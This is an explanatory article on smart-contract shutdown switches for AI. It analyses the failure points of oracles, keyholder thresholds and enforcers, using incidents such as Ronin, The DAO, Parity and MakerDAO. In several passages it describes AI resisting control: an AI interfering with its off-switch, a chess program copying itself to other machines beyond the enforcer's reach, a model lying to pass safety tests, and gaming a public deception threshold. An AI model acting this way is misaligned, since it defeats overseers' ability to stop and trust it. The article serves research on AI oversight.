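# Smart contracts as shutdown mechanisms for AI systems

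## What a smart-contract shutdown switch would be, and who has proposed one

A smart-contract shutdown switch is a proposed way of turning off an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The decision would rest with a program on a blockchain, not with the company that runs the AI, and no single party could alter or stop that program. An operator may have commercial reasons to keep a dangerous system running, an attacker may have taken over the operator's controls, and a capable enough AI may interfere with any off-switch it can reach. Because the program runs on thousands of computers at once, it is supposed to be safe from interference by the operator, the attacker or the AI. Writers on AI safety have suggested the idea since at least 2014, sometimes in a sentence or two and once in a full paper.

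### The working parts

A *digital signature* is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this keyholder signed exactly this message, and nobody without the secret key can forge the signature. A group can share control of a decision through a keyholder threshold, or m-of-n rule, under which an order counts only if at least m of n named keyholders sign it.

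A *blockchain* is a record that many computers keep in identical copies and extend by common rules, one block of entries at a time. Thousands of independent machines hold copies of a public chain, which makes its history "practically immutable" in the words of *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on AI agents that outlive their owners. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that someone trying to falsify the record of Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, would have to do as much computing work as all the other participants combined.

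*Finality* is the point after which nobody can reverse a recorded entry under the chain's normal rules. Before then, the network may hold two conflicting versions of the newest blocks, and an entry in the version it discards can be lost. A shutdown order that is recorded but not yet final could therefore still disappear.

A *smart contract* is a program that a blockchain's computers store and run, and its recorded state can change only according to the program's own rules. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed the idea in 1993, before any blockchain existed. His model was the vending machine, which completes a sale without a shopkeeper to check the terms. A *shutdown contract* is a smart contract whose state records whether an AI system may keep running.

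A smart contract cannot read anything outside its blockchain. An *oracle* is a person, group or device that reports outside facts to the contract, such as a price, a rainfall reading or the amount of computing a data centre has done. The contract's code can check who signed a report, but not whether the report is true.

A *secure enclave* is a part of a processor designed to keep code and keys hidden from the machine's owner. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which code it is running. A remote user who trusts the chip's maker can use it to confirm that the machine is running an unaltered copy of the approved program.

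### Five links

To get from a dangerous event to a stopped machine, any switch of this kind needs five things to happen in order.

1. A *trigger condition* occurs: the fact which, once reported, makes the contract order a shutdown.
2. An oracle reports it.
3. The contract decides. Its code compares the report with its rules and changes the recorded state.
4. The decision reaches the machine.
5. An *enforcer* stops the machine. This may be an operator, a cloud provider, an enclave or a chip.

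A hypothetical data centre has a licence that allows at most 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on any one training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Its 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10²² an hour together, so a run that never pauses reaches the limit in about 116 days. Computing is well suited to such a scheme. A 2024 report that researchers produced with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called computing "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

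The trigger condition is a total above 10²⁶. A sealed meter in the building acts as the oracle, signing a reading every hour and sending it to the contract. The contract's code adds up the readings. The 2,778th reading takes the total past the limit, and the code changes the recorded state from "may run" to "must stop". A small program at the data centre checks the chain every few minutes. Once the change is final, the program detects it and notifies a shift manager or an automatic controller, which then cuts the power to the racks.

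This arrangement can fail in several ways. The company could split its run into two halves of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, so that the trigger condition never occurs, although the resulting model may be just as dangerous. If the meter reads ten per cent low, the order arrives almost thirteen days late, after 1.11 × 10²⁶ operations, even though the contract's code has run correctly. If somebody unplugs the cable that connects the data centre to the chain, the order is recorded on thousands of computers but doesn't reach the data centre. The manager could also read the order and do nothing.

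A blockchain prevents somebody from quietly raising the limit, deleting a reading or changing "must stop" back to "may run", but it prevents none of the failures described above. This tamper resistance is the whole reason for using a blockchain here, and it applies only to the third link.

If each of the five links works 95 per cent of the time when needed, and the links fail independently, the switch works about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With a contract that never fails, the figure rises to about 81 per cent (0.95⁴). The 95 per cent is made up, but whatever the true figure, improving the contract cannot make the switch more reliable than the other four links together. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an adversary will attack whichever link is weakest.

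### Two things called a kill switch

A search for "smart contract kill switch" mostly turns up work on a different problem, how to stop a smart contract. Seneviratne (2024), in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, surveyed nine blockchain platforms in light of the European Union's Data Act, which requires that data-sharing contracts can be safely terminated and interrupted, among other things. She found that Ethereum, the best-known platform for smart contracts, has no outside mechanism for forcing a contract to stop, so the programmer has to build one in beforehand. It can be a self-destruct function that removes the contract's code, a pause flag that disables its sensitive functions, or a front contract that passes every call to a replaceable program behind it. Without such a mechanism, stopping a contract takes drastic measures. In 2016, the Ethereum community had to change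 the rules of the entire network to halt one rogue contract, The DAO, and those who objected continued on a separate chain.

In the second sense, the one that matters here, the contract is a switch that stops an AI. If the contract has its own kill switch, whoever controls it can disable the AI's off-switch. But if nobody can pause or destroy the contract, nobody can repair it when a bug makes it order shutdowns for no reason. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, describes in its developer documentation how an attacker triggered the kill switch of a shared library, code that many other contracts relied on. Over 500,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, got stuck in wallets whose users had assumed that the library would always work. A shutdown contract built on shared code could stop working in the same way, even if nobody had touched the contract itself.

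*Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that the guarantees that protect a smart contract from interference also protect an AI agent running on the same infrastructure. When the agent's keys are sealed in a secure enclave, even the company that deployed it cannot sign in its place.

Lawyers have recently begun using the phrase in a third sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls for a "legal kill switch", a term in an agreement that lets a user revoke an AI agent's authority, along with every credential the agent has passed to sub-agents. This withdraws permissions but may leave the machine running.

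### Omohundro's suggestion

Omohundro wrote his 2014 article for the newsletter of a computing society's AI interest group, when Ethereum was still in development. Most of it concerns money and commerce. At the end he turns to AI safety, observing that self-driving cars will have to follow the rules of the road, autonomous businesses will have to follow securities law, and automated markets will have to levy the right taxes. He writes that smart contracts are "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on such systems, but he does not mention shutdown or explain how a contract would restrain a car. His closing sentence asks for "many new insights and innovative ideas".

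Omohundro did address the oracle and the enforcer, the links at either end of the chain. He argued that contracts dealing with the physical world will need AI systems to translate sensor readings into precise terms, and human or robotic agents to carry out the results. In an O'Reilly interview, *Our future sits at the intersection of artificial intelligence and blockchain*, he again said that programs on a blockchain need intelligent "sensors and actuators". He also said that the technology might prove powerful enough to regulate AI.

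Omohundro's favourite example of a hidden danger, which he gives in the same interview, poses a difficulty for the idea. It is a program whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it play better, so unless something in its goals counts against it, the program has a reason to break into other computers and run itself there. An AI that has done this is no longer on the machine that the enforcer controls. Using AI systems as oracles is a further worry, because the switch for one AI then depends on another behaving well.

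### Carlson's axioms

Five years later Kristen Carlson, of the neurosurgery department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, developed the idea into a general scheme. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. The term "distributed ledger" covers blockchains and similar systems. Carlson took existing catalogues of the ways in which AI could become dangerous and asked what would block each one. She calls the answers axioms, though they are closer to design requirements, and claims that together they are necessary and sufficient for safe AGI. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because by "ensuring" safety she means reducing the probability of a dangerous outcome as far as possible.

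Carlson (2019) listed eleven axioms in the February 2019 preprint: licensed access to AGI technology, ethics stored on a ledger, a ledger-based morality that forbids force and fraud, a control structure with those values at its root, identification codes for components, "configuration items", secure digital identity, smart contracts, decentralised applications, an audit trail, and social ostracism (denying resources to an errant AI). The version that the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* published in July added a twelfth, game theory and mechanism design.

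The shutdown mechanism combines several of these. Every critical piece of hardware and software carries a unique code, so that a ledger entry can refer to it. Each also carries a configuration item, a small program with settings that components use to check one another and report errors. Carlson borrows this idea from disaster-recovery planning. On a ledger, the configuration item becomes a smart contract between the component and the system around it. If any party detects a broken clause, the component must not start or, if it is already running, must shut down. The preprint's abstract describes using the audit trail to find components that cause failures and "shut them down remotely and/or automatically". The published abstract omits that phrase, but the mechanism is still in the body of the article.

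Carlson models the default state on cell division. A dividing cell has checkpoints it must pass before it enters the next stage, and she wants AI components to stay blocked in the same way until every party to the contract is satisfied. She gives the example of identity certificates, which expire unless someone verifies the holder again. Later writers developed this into a *permit to run*, under which an AI runs only while it holds a recent signed permission. Blocking by default seems to me the most useful idea in the paper, because a cut cable then stops the AI instead of preventing its shutdown.

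Giving every party a veto, however, makes wrongful shutdowns more likely. If 100 parties each independently raise a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, about one check in ten will trigger a shutdown without an emergency (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). For access to critical algorithms, Carlson considers thresholds of two thirds or all of the signatories to a set of AI principles, but for shutdown she names no threshold and refers only to "any" stakeholder.

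Carlson's reason for using contracts is speed. A malevolent AGI might arise "within a fraction of a second", and successive generations of AI might replace one another just as fast, so people could neither notice nor respond in time. Automatic contracts would have to act for them. But automation removes the human delay only from the third link. Something still has to detect the violation within that fraction of a second, and a ledger whose many computers must agree on each entry may not be quick enough to record it.

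Carlson also concedes that the axioms alone do not seem to handle a single AI that overpowers everyone else. For that case she proposes a large group of AGIs, perhaps 500, that would have to reach agreement on the ledger before anyone could unlock the technology for the next generation. This group would consist of AGIs "whose values are aligned with humanity's", which is the outcome the axioms were supposed to produce.

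Set against the five links, the proposal looks like this:

| Link | What Carlson specifies | What she assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | A broken or unmet clause in any contract that covers the component | That someone can write the clauses for dangerous behaviour |
| Oracle | Any party to the contract may raise the alarm | That the party can detect the violation; she gives no method |
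| Contract | Component codes, configuration items, an audit trail | A suitable ledger and working code |
| Path to the machine | Contracts embedded in all significant connected devices | That the devices stay connected and receive the order |
| Enforcer | Components must be able to refuse activation or shut down | That builders include this ability and nobody removes it |

Licensing is Carlson's partial answer to the last row, because a builder who wants the critical components has to accept the terms that come with them. It works only while those components are hard to get elsewhere. Carlson acknowledges this limit in her table of dangers, where she writes that some dangers, "such as if the means is already available", have no solution. She also says that the axioms leave varying amounts of implementation to be worked out, and she calls for simulations before anyone relies on them.

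According to the published review record, Carlson's article went through one round of review with two anonymous reviewers and was published five weeks after submission. The first reviewer called the research solid but found the organisation confusing, and asked for clearer objectives, a comparison with earlier work, fewer large tables in the main text and no first-person singular. The second wanted an outline at the end of the introduction, some text between two headings and a corrected subsection title. Neither asked how a party to a contract would detect a violation or what would make a machine obey, so publication is weak evidence that the scheme would work.

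### Since 2019

Two proposals would have a smart contract freeze AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a "Guardian Contract" that halts an agent when its reasoning drifts outside its mandate. *AgentCity* (2026) supplies pseudocode and the numbers that Carlson left out: at most 40 uses of software tools per agent per task, at most 120 messages per task node, and a freeze when an agent's reasoning departs from its mandate by more than two standard deviations. Human adjudicators can change these limits. The oracle has to measure how far an agent's reasoning has strayed, which is much harder than counting messages.

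Other proposals put the switch in hardware. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed chips that need fresh signatures every week. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 design from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that work only under a valid operating licence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026, and it was still in committee in late November. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means of shutting them down.

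## The contract: who can trip it, and who can change it

A shutdown contract can be a very short program. It stores one of three states and checks who is asking to change it:

```
state = RUNNING

pause:      if state is RUNNING
            and 3 of 9 stop keys have signed:         state = PAUSED

shut down:  if state is RUNNING or PAUSED
            and 5 of 9 stop keys have signed:         state = SHUT_DOWN

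restart:    if state is PAUSED
            and 7 of 9 restart keys have signed
            and 48 hours have passed since then:      state = RUNNING
```

Programmers call this a *state machine*, a list of states and the allowed moves between them. No move leads out of SHUT_DOWN, so nobody can restart the AI through this contract. A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken permanent shutdown, so a pause needs fewer signatures.

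Restarting requires a different set of keys. If the same keys controlled both pausing and restarting, anyone who stole enough of them could lift a justified pause as well as order an unjustified one. Seneviratne recommends separate keys for pausing and unpausing, and new keys after each use. *Axient* (2026), a prediction market design, lets a guardian pause risky operations across the whole system at once, but lifting the pause requires a governance decision that takes effect only after a delay.

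Some financial contracts end a pause automatically. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) describes how Lido, a large Ethereum service, keeps a registry of people who may each pause a particular contract for a limited time. The time limit makes sense for Lido because it caps the damage a bad pauser can do to other people's money. It would be a mistake for a dangerous AI, because the system would restart when the timer ran out, whether or not anybody had fixed it.

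### Who may trip the switch

The simplest rule lets one keyholder order a stop. In 2024, the lending service Liqwid gave its core team a single-signature "kill switch" that could halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if a price oracle failed. The example comes from *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains. Liqwid also had a group of guardians who could order a pause with four signatures. A single key is quick to use, but it is the easiest arrangement to attack, and nobody can act if the keyholder is asleep.

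A threshold such as 5-of-9 spreads the power over several people. A token vote spreads it further, to everyone who owns a protocol's tokens, usually with one vote per token. But anyone who buys enough tokens can control the vote. In Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate*, critics complained that Sky, the lending system formerly called MakerDAO, pushed an emergency measure through with minimal explanation. Its founder, Rune Christensen, replied that the measure was necessary to prevent a takeover of the voting.

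The contract can also act without a human signature, as in the earlier data centre example. No signer can then be bribed or delay the shutdown, but the contract covers only the emergencies its programmers thought of, and it acts on whatever the oracle reports.

The choice has a large effect on speed. Elem and Talmon examined 52 well-documented interventions in blockchain emergencies, mostly thefts. Fixed sets of keyholders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes, while councils with a defined mandate took 60 to 90 minutes and votes took days to weeks. The slower methods scored higher on success, with keyholders at 38 per cent, councils at 54 per cent and votes at 88 per cent. These scores don't support stopping an AI by vote, because the sample included only five votes, and in two of them somebody else had frozen the money before the vote recovered it.

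Their cost model makes the trade-off explicit:

Expected cost = standing cost of concentrated power + Σ Pr(event) × (time to contain × damage per hour + disruption)

The sum covers every kind of emergency that might happen. If an emergency does $1 million of damage an hour, keyholders who need half an hour to act allow $500,000 of damage, while a three-day vote allows $72 million. This damage is weighed against the cost of letting a few people hold such a power permanently, which the system's owners bear even if no emergency ever comes. Elem and Talmon concede that nobody can estimate that cost with much confidence.

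### The arithmetic of thresholds

An m-of-n threshold can fail in two ways. An attacker who controls at least m keys can trigger the contract wrongfully. If at least n − m + 1 keyholders are out of reach, too few remain to trigger it when they should.

Let p be the chance that an attacker controls any given key, and q the chance that any given keyholder is unreachable in an emergency. If the keyholders are independent of one another, then

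P(wrongful) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

P(missed) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n − m + 1 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k keyholders out of n.

If each of nine keyholders has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised over a year, the chance that an attacker gets no keys is 63.0 per cent, exactly one key 29.9 per cent, and exactly two 6.3 per cent. The chance of three or more, enough for a wrongful trigger under a 3-of-9 rule, is about 0.8 per cent. Under a 7-of-9 rule, an order is blocked if three or more keyholders are unreachable. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance of that is about 5.3 per cent.

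| Signatures needed | Wrongful trigger, per year | Missed trigger, per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | under 0.0001% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.84% | 0.0003% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.064% | 0.006% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | under 0.00001% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | under 0.00001% | 61% |

The middle rows do well on both counts. Whether 4-of-9 or 5-of-9 is better depends on which mistake is worse and how often emergencies happen. If a missed trigger would be a catastrophe and a wrongful one would only lose a week of computing, 4-of-9 is better. Requiring every signature is unworkable because a single absentee blocks the order. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) proposes a scoring system for the security of *bridges*, services that move tokens from one blockchain to another. It scores a unanimous rule for pausing a bridge no higher than a single key, and it withholds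 the top mark from a manual pause that nobody has tested.

The table understates missed triggers under the high thresholds. Its missed-trigger column ignores compromise, because a keyholder whose key has been copied can still sign with it. But a keyholder who has been bribed or threatened will stay silent in a real emergency. If every compromise is of that sort, each keyholder signs with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and missed triggers rise from 5.3 to 13 per cent under 7-of-9 and to about 0.5 per cent under 5-of-9. Thieves who are after money want signatures, but an operator who wants to keep a dangerous AI running (or the AI itself) wants keyholders to stay silent. Under 7-of-9, only three of them have to do so to prevent a shutdown.

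### Keys that fail together

All of these figures assume that keys are lost or stolen independently of one another, and bridge thefts give good reason to doubt that. Under the assumptions used above, five keys out of nine would be lost about once in 30,000 years. In March 2022 attackers took about 625 million dollars from Ronin, a bridge that released funds on five signatures out of nine. The contract worked as written, but the attackers held five keys. Four belonged to the company that built Ronin, and the fifth belonged to an organisation that had earlier allowed that company to sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission.

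Ahmadvand and colleagues list 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026. In eleven of them, the attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release, and those eleven account for $1.1 billion of the $3.5 billion lost. Such attacks recur, but the list gives no failure rate because it leaves out bridges that were never hacked.

Nobody can check the keyholders' independence by looking at the chain either, because nine addresses may all belong to one person. Ahmadvand and colleagues ask whether a bridge's signers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other chain, and they score the bridge on the worst of the four. The keyholders of a shutdown contract would need similar checks. They might all work for AI companies, use the same brand of hardware wallet, live under the same government, which could order them not to sign,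 or learn of emergencies through the same messaging service, which an attacker could cut.

Even a small weakness shared by all the keys can make a wrongful trigger much more likely than independent compromises would. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a flaw in the keyholders' wallet software exposes all nine keys. The annual chance of a wrongful trigger is then at least 1 per cent under every rule in the table, including 9-of-9. For 5-of-9, that is about 300 times the figure for keys compromised independently. Giving the nine keyholders different wallets would help more than raising the threshold.

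### A contract that nobody can alter, or one that somebody can repair

Many contracts can also be changed without meeting the threshold. If the address that users call passes those calls to a replaceable program, whoever holds the upgrade key can swap in new code, so a 5-of-9 rule with a single upgrade key behind it is really a 1-of-1 rule. The keyholder could, for example, install code that always allows the AI to run.

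Without an upgrade key, nobody can change the contract, but nobody can fix its bugs either. If a bug triggers a shutdown whenever the sum of the readings ends in zero, it will keep doing so unless every enforcer is persuaded to follow a different contract. If enforcers are easy to persuade, the operator can also persuade them to switch.

A common compromise is a *timelock*, a compulsory wait between announcing a change and making it. Ahmadvand and colleagues found the timing for seven hacks that followed a change to a bridge's code or controllers, and in four of them the theft came within an hour. At DIMO it came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade, too soon for an alarm alone to help. They give their best mark for upgrades to a delay of at least 48 hours, though they admit the cut-off is a matter of judgement.

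For a shutdown contract, a two-day delay would give the stop keyholders time to shut the AI down before hostile new code took effect. It would also delay legitimate repairs, so a bug that paused the AI for no reason would keep it paused for at least two days. A company training a model can tolerate that, but a hospital that depends on the model may not be able to.

Balancer, a trading protocol, let its developers pause a new pool of funds for a fixed period, after which the power expired and no one could control the pool. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw that older and newer pools shared. According to Elem and Talmon, the developers paused the newer pools and contained the loss, but they could not pause pools whose period had run out. Elem and Talmon conclude that a power to pause should expire only after security milestones, such as a formal proof of the code, and not on a set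 date. AI systems change from month to month, though, so a proof about a shutdown contract would do little to show whether its trigger conditions still fit the system it is meant to shut down.

### The DAO and Parity

Two accidents on Ethereum show what happens when the code is wrong and nobody has a key to fix it.

The DAO was an investment fund that existed only as a smart contract. Its withdrawal function sent out an investor's ether before it reduced that investor's balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a second contract, which called the function again each time it received ether, before the balance had changed. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly 50 million dollars. Some people argued that the attacker was entitled to the money because the DAO's code had run as written.

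On 20 July most of the network switched to software containing an exception that moved the ether to a new contract, from which the investors could withdraw their money. A majority of the people who ran Ethereum could therefore alter the contract. They had 33 days to argue about it only because a waiting period in The DAO's own code kept the attacker from spending what he had taken. An AI that had evaded a faulty shutdown contract would face no such restriction. The community could also cancel a shutdown order in the same way, if enough of its members had a financial stake in the AI.

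The shared library in Cloudflare's example belonged to Parity, a software company. To save on fees, Parity's m-of-n wallets all used the library's code. After thieves exploited a flaw in the wallets in July 2017, Parity released a repaired library, but nobody set an owner for the library itself. In November a user called the function that sets an owner, made himself the owner, and then called the function that destroys the contract. Cloudflare's documentation calls him an attacker, but he wrote that it was an accident.

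All 587 wallets that relied on the library stopped working, trapping about 514,000 ether. No owner had lost a key and every signature threshold was intact, but a stranger had removed the code that counted the signatures. The obvious remedy was another exception like the one made for The DAO, but a majority in an April 2018 vote of ether holders opposed it, and the ether is still trapped. If a shutdown contract lost its code this way, its last recorded state would remain "may run", and five valid signatures could not change it.

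### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module

The closest thing to a shutdown contract with a long public history comes from finance. MakerDAO, now Sky, issues Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar and backed by collateral that borrowers deposit. Its Emergency Shutdown Module could close the whole system and let people claim the collateral. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis of the design, explains that the module existed so that a minority of holders of MKR, the voting token, could shut the protocol down.

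According to MakerDAO's *ESM* documentation, MKR holders who wanted a shutdown deposited tokens in the module and lost them permanently, whether or not the shutdown went ahead. Once the deposits reached a minimum, anyone could trigger the shutdown. The designers intended it to protect against a critical bug or a hostile majority in control of the votes.

Charging signers money discourages frivolous triggers, but it also means that the people who save the system pay for everyone else, so there may be no volunteers in a true emergency. According to the documentation, deposits were also public and an ordinary vote could disarm the module, so a holder who deposited too little to trigger it would warn the majority he was trying to stop. The documentation therefore advises holders who want to trigger the module to coordinate in private first, ideally with cryptography that hides how much they have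 committed. The stop keyholders of an AI would face the same problem if they signed on the chain one at a time, where the operator could see them. They could avoid it by collecting the signatures in private and submitting them together.

The threshold rose over the years. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold* (2022) polled voters on raising it from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. Sky's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments* (2024) included an increase from 300,000 to 500,000 among several measures put to a single vote. There were originally only about a million MKR, so at 500,000 the minority that the module was supposed to protect would have needed around half of all the tokens. The same vote also covered registering several "standby spells", prewritten emergency measures that voters could enact without the usual delay. Each has one narrow function, such as cutting off new borrowing.

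In May 2025 Sky (2025) asked its voters to disable the module by setting the threshold to infinity. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit*, which reviews the code for that change, confirms that the change disables the module but does not cover the economic consequences. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* documentation now describes the module as deprecated. Elem and Talmon attribute its retirement to the risk of malicious triggering and the enormous effort of unwinding such a system.

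They also report that no major protocol has ever carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis. MakerDAO did close its older system, Sai, but as a planned retirement. According to MakerDAO's *A Guide to Single-Collateral Dai (Sai) Shutdown* (2020), a poll on the closure opened on 30 March, and The Block's *MakerDAO shuts down the Single-Collateral DAI system* (2020) reported on 12 May that it was done. The process took 43 days, with no urgency. The best-known switch of this kind became steadily harder to trigger and was eventually disabled, and the emergency it was built for never arose. It also had an advantage that a shutdown contract for an AI lacks, because everything it needed to stop was on the same blockchain.

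### Termination on nine platforms, and in EU law

How much control anyone has over a contract depends on the blockchain it runs on. In Seneviratne's survey, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Cardano and Solana have no outside means of stopping a contract, although developers on Solana can replace their program with a new version. On Aptos and Sui, termination depends on conditions written into the contract. On IOTA, each contract can have its own committee of machines to run it. Hyperledger Fabric and Corda are for businesses that know one another, and their administrators can intervene in a contract directly. This makes repairs easy, but administrators could also cancel a shutdown order, which removes the main reason for putting it on a blockchain.

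The survey looks mostly at contracts, but the people who run a chain can sometimes override them. A scan of 166 blockchains that Elem and Talmon cite found that 16 already had functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with minor changes. Any of these 35 chains would be a poor choice for a contract that is supposed to resist pressure.

One of the methods in the survey, Ethereum's self-destruct function, is now much less useful. Seneviratne noted a proposal to abolish it, and an upgrade in March 2024 restricted it, so that it now deletes a contract's code only within the transaction that created the contract. An accident exactly like Parity's can no longer happen on Ethereum, but the owners of a faulty shutdown contract can no longer delete it either. They have to rely on a pause or an upgrade that they built in beforehand.

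Article 36 of the EU's Data Act (Article 30 in the draft, and in Seneviratne's paper) applies to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it requires safe termination, robust access controls, archives of the transactions and code, and consistency with the agreement behind the contract. An AI shutdown contract would normally fall outside the article. If lawmakers extended the duty of safe termination to it, somebody would have to hold a key that interrupts the off-switch, which would again raise the question of who may use it.

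Article 36 may not survive, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" on data that would remove its requirements. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the change as a move from a legal obligation to harmonised technical standards. In June 2026 a draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) warned that deletion "risks removing important minimum safeguards" and argued for keeping minimum rules on security and controllability. Later that month the two lead committees had still only reached the draft report stage, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The omnibus on AI that the EU agreed in May 2026 is a separate law and did not change Article 36.

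### The same keyholders without a blockchain

To see how much the enforcer gains from a contract, suppose the nine keyholders do without one. Five of them sign a one-line order to stop a named system and publish it in an ordinary public log, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to expose fraudulent security certificates. The enforcer has the nine public keys and counts the signatures itself.

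A shutdown system that uses signed orders and a public log instead of a blockchain can still require a threshold of signatures, because checking five signatures takes a few lines of code and doesn't need a network of thousands of computers. It also keeps most of the protection against censorship. The operator of a single log might refuse an entry, or show different readers different versions of the log, but a signed order is valid wherever it appears, so the keyholders can post it in ten logs, send it to newspapers and telephone the data centre.

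The blockchain is more useful when an order can be superseded. If a machine receives a valid restart order, the signatures alone don't show whether someone has hidden a newer pause order from it. Similarly, a machine with an outdated list of keyholders might keep executing orders from people who have since been removed. A chain provides a single agreed sequence, so a machine with a working connection can look up the latest state. This hardly matters for a permanent shutdown, because one valid order is enough and no later entry can revoke it.

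Unlike a log, a contract can also hold money. An AI company might lock up a deposit that it forfeits if it ignores an order. A contract can apply a rule automatically, without anyone's signature, although an enforcer could make the same calculation from signed meter readings in a log.

Along with these benefits, a smart contract adds new sources of failure: its code, its upgrade key, any libraries it uses, and the politics of the chain. Parity's customers had all the signatures they needed, but their funds were frozen when a library their wallets shared was destroyed, so they would have been better off with a system that required only signatures on paper.

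## The oracle: how the contract learns that an AI should be stopped

Somebody must first find out that the AI has become dangerous, whether nine keyholders sign a shutdown order or a contract applies a rule by itself. Keyholders can phone an engineer or ask to see the logs, but a contract that acts without them has only its oracle. How much can go wrong depends on what the oracle has to find out to tell whether the trigger condition is met.

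### Measured, declared and judged triggers

A *measured* trigger is a quantity passing a set threshold, such as the number of operations in a training run or the megawatts a building draws. Two competent people using the same instrument will agree on whether it has passed. An expired licence is even easier to detect, because every block carries a timestamp that the contract can compare with the expiry date. The contract needs outside input only if the licensor signs a renewal.

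A *declared* trigger is an announcement by someone entitled to make it, such as a regulator who declares an emergency. The contract only has to check the regulator's signature, because officials have already decided that there is an emergency. But if the announcement isn't a signed message in a fixed format, someone has to interpret it. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes such a case. Traders on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, had staked more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its American platform by the end of the year. In November it opened the platform to a small group of testers, and the traders disagreed about whether it had gone "live".

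A *judged* trigger is a conclusion that somebody has to draw from evidence, for example that a model is deceiving its operators. If the model gives a false answer in a safety test, it may have made a mistake or it may have lied in order to pass, and the logs contain the same text in both cases.

Most emergencies for which people want an off-switch are of this last sort. A limit on computing is a rough proxy for danger, since a weather model and a model that could help build weapons may both use 10²⁶ operations. A declaration helps only after some official has noticed the danger. A contract could set a limit on a measurable sign of deception, such as how often a model's stated reasons conflict with its actions, but if the contract is public, the operator or the AI could read the limit and keep the number just below it.

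The drafters also cannot settle every question of meaning beforehand. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,570 updates to their rules, nearly all of them clarifications by the questions' creators. In 83 per cent of the 1,711 cases where he could match a clarification to a request for an answer, the clarification came after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. There was only about one update for every 118 questions, but a single update could be decisive for a shutdown contract, because whoever may clarify "deceiving its operators" once an AI is under suspicion has as much power over the outcome as the oracle.

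### Signed readings and medians

The simplest oracle is a single source, such as a regulator or a meter, that signs its messages. Each message contains the system's name, the reading, the time and a serial number. The contract checks the signature and rejects any message whose serial number has already been used. Without the serial number check, anyone could resend last month's low reading or last year's emergency message.

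The signature proves only which key approved the message, so one must still trust the keyholder, the instrument and whoever guards the key. This is hardly a drawback for a declared trigger, since the regulator's declaration is itself the trigger. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) compares ways of settling bets and notes that Kalshi, a centralised rival of Polymarket, relies on a single operator. The paper counts the operator's need to attend to every question as a weakness, but shutdowns should be rare enough for that not to matter.

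A committee removes the dependence on one key. Several reporters each sign a reading, and the contract takes the *median*, the middle value. Suppose the limit is 10 (in units of 10²⁵ operations), four honest reporters submit 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4, and the operator has bribed a fifth to submit 2.0. The average is 8.6, below the limit, but the median is 10.2, above it. If the number of reporters is odd and fewer than half of them lie, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest readings. For a yes-or-no report, the median is the majority's answer.

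The median of a committee's reports shows only what the middle member reported. Anyone relying on it must trust that most members are honest and that they don't all depend on the same faulty source, since they would then agree on a wrong value.

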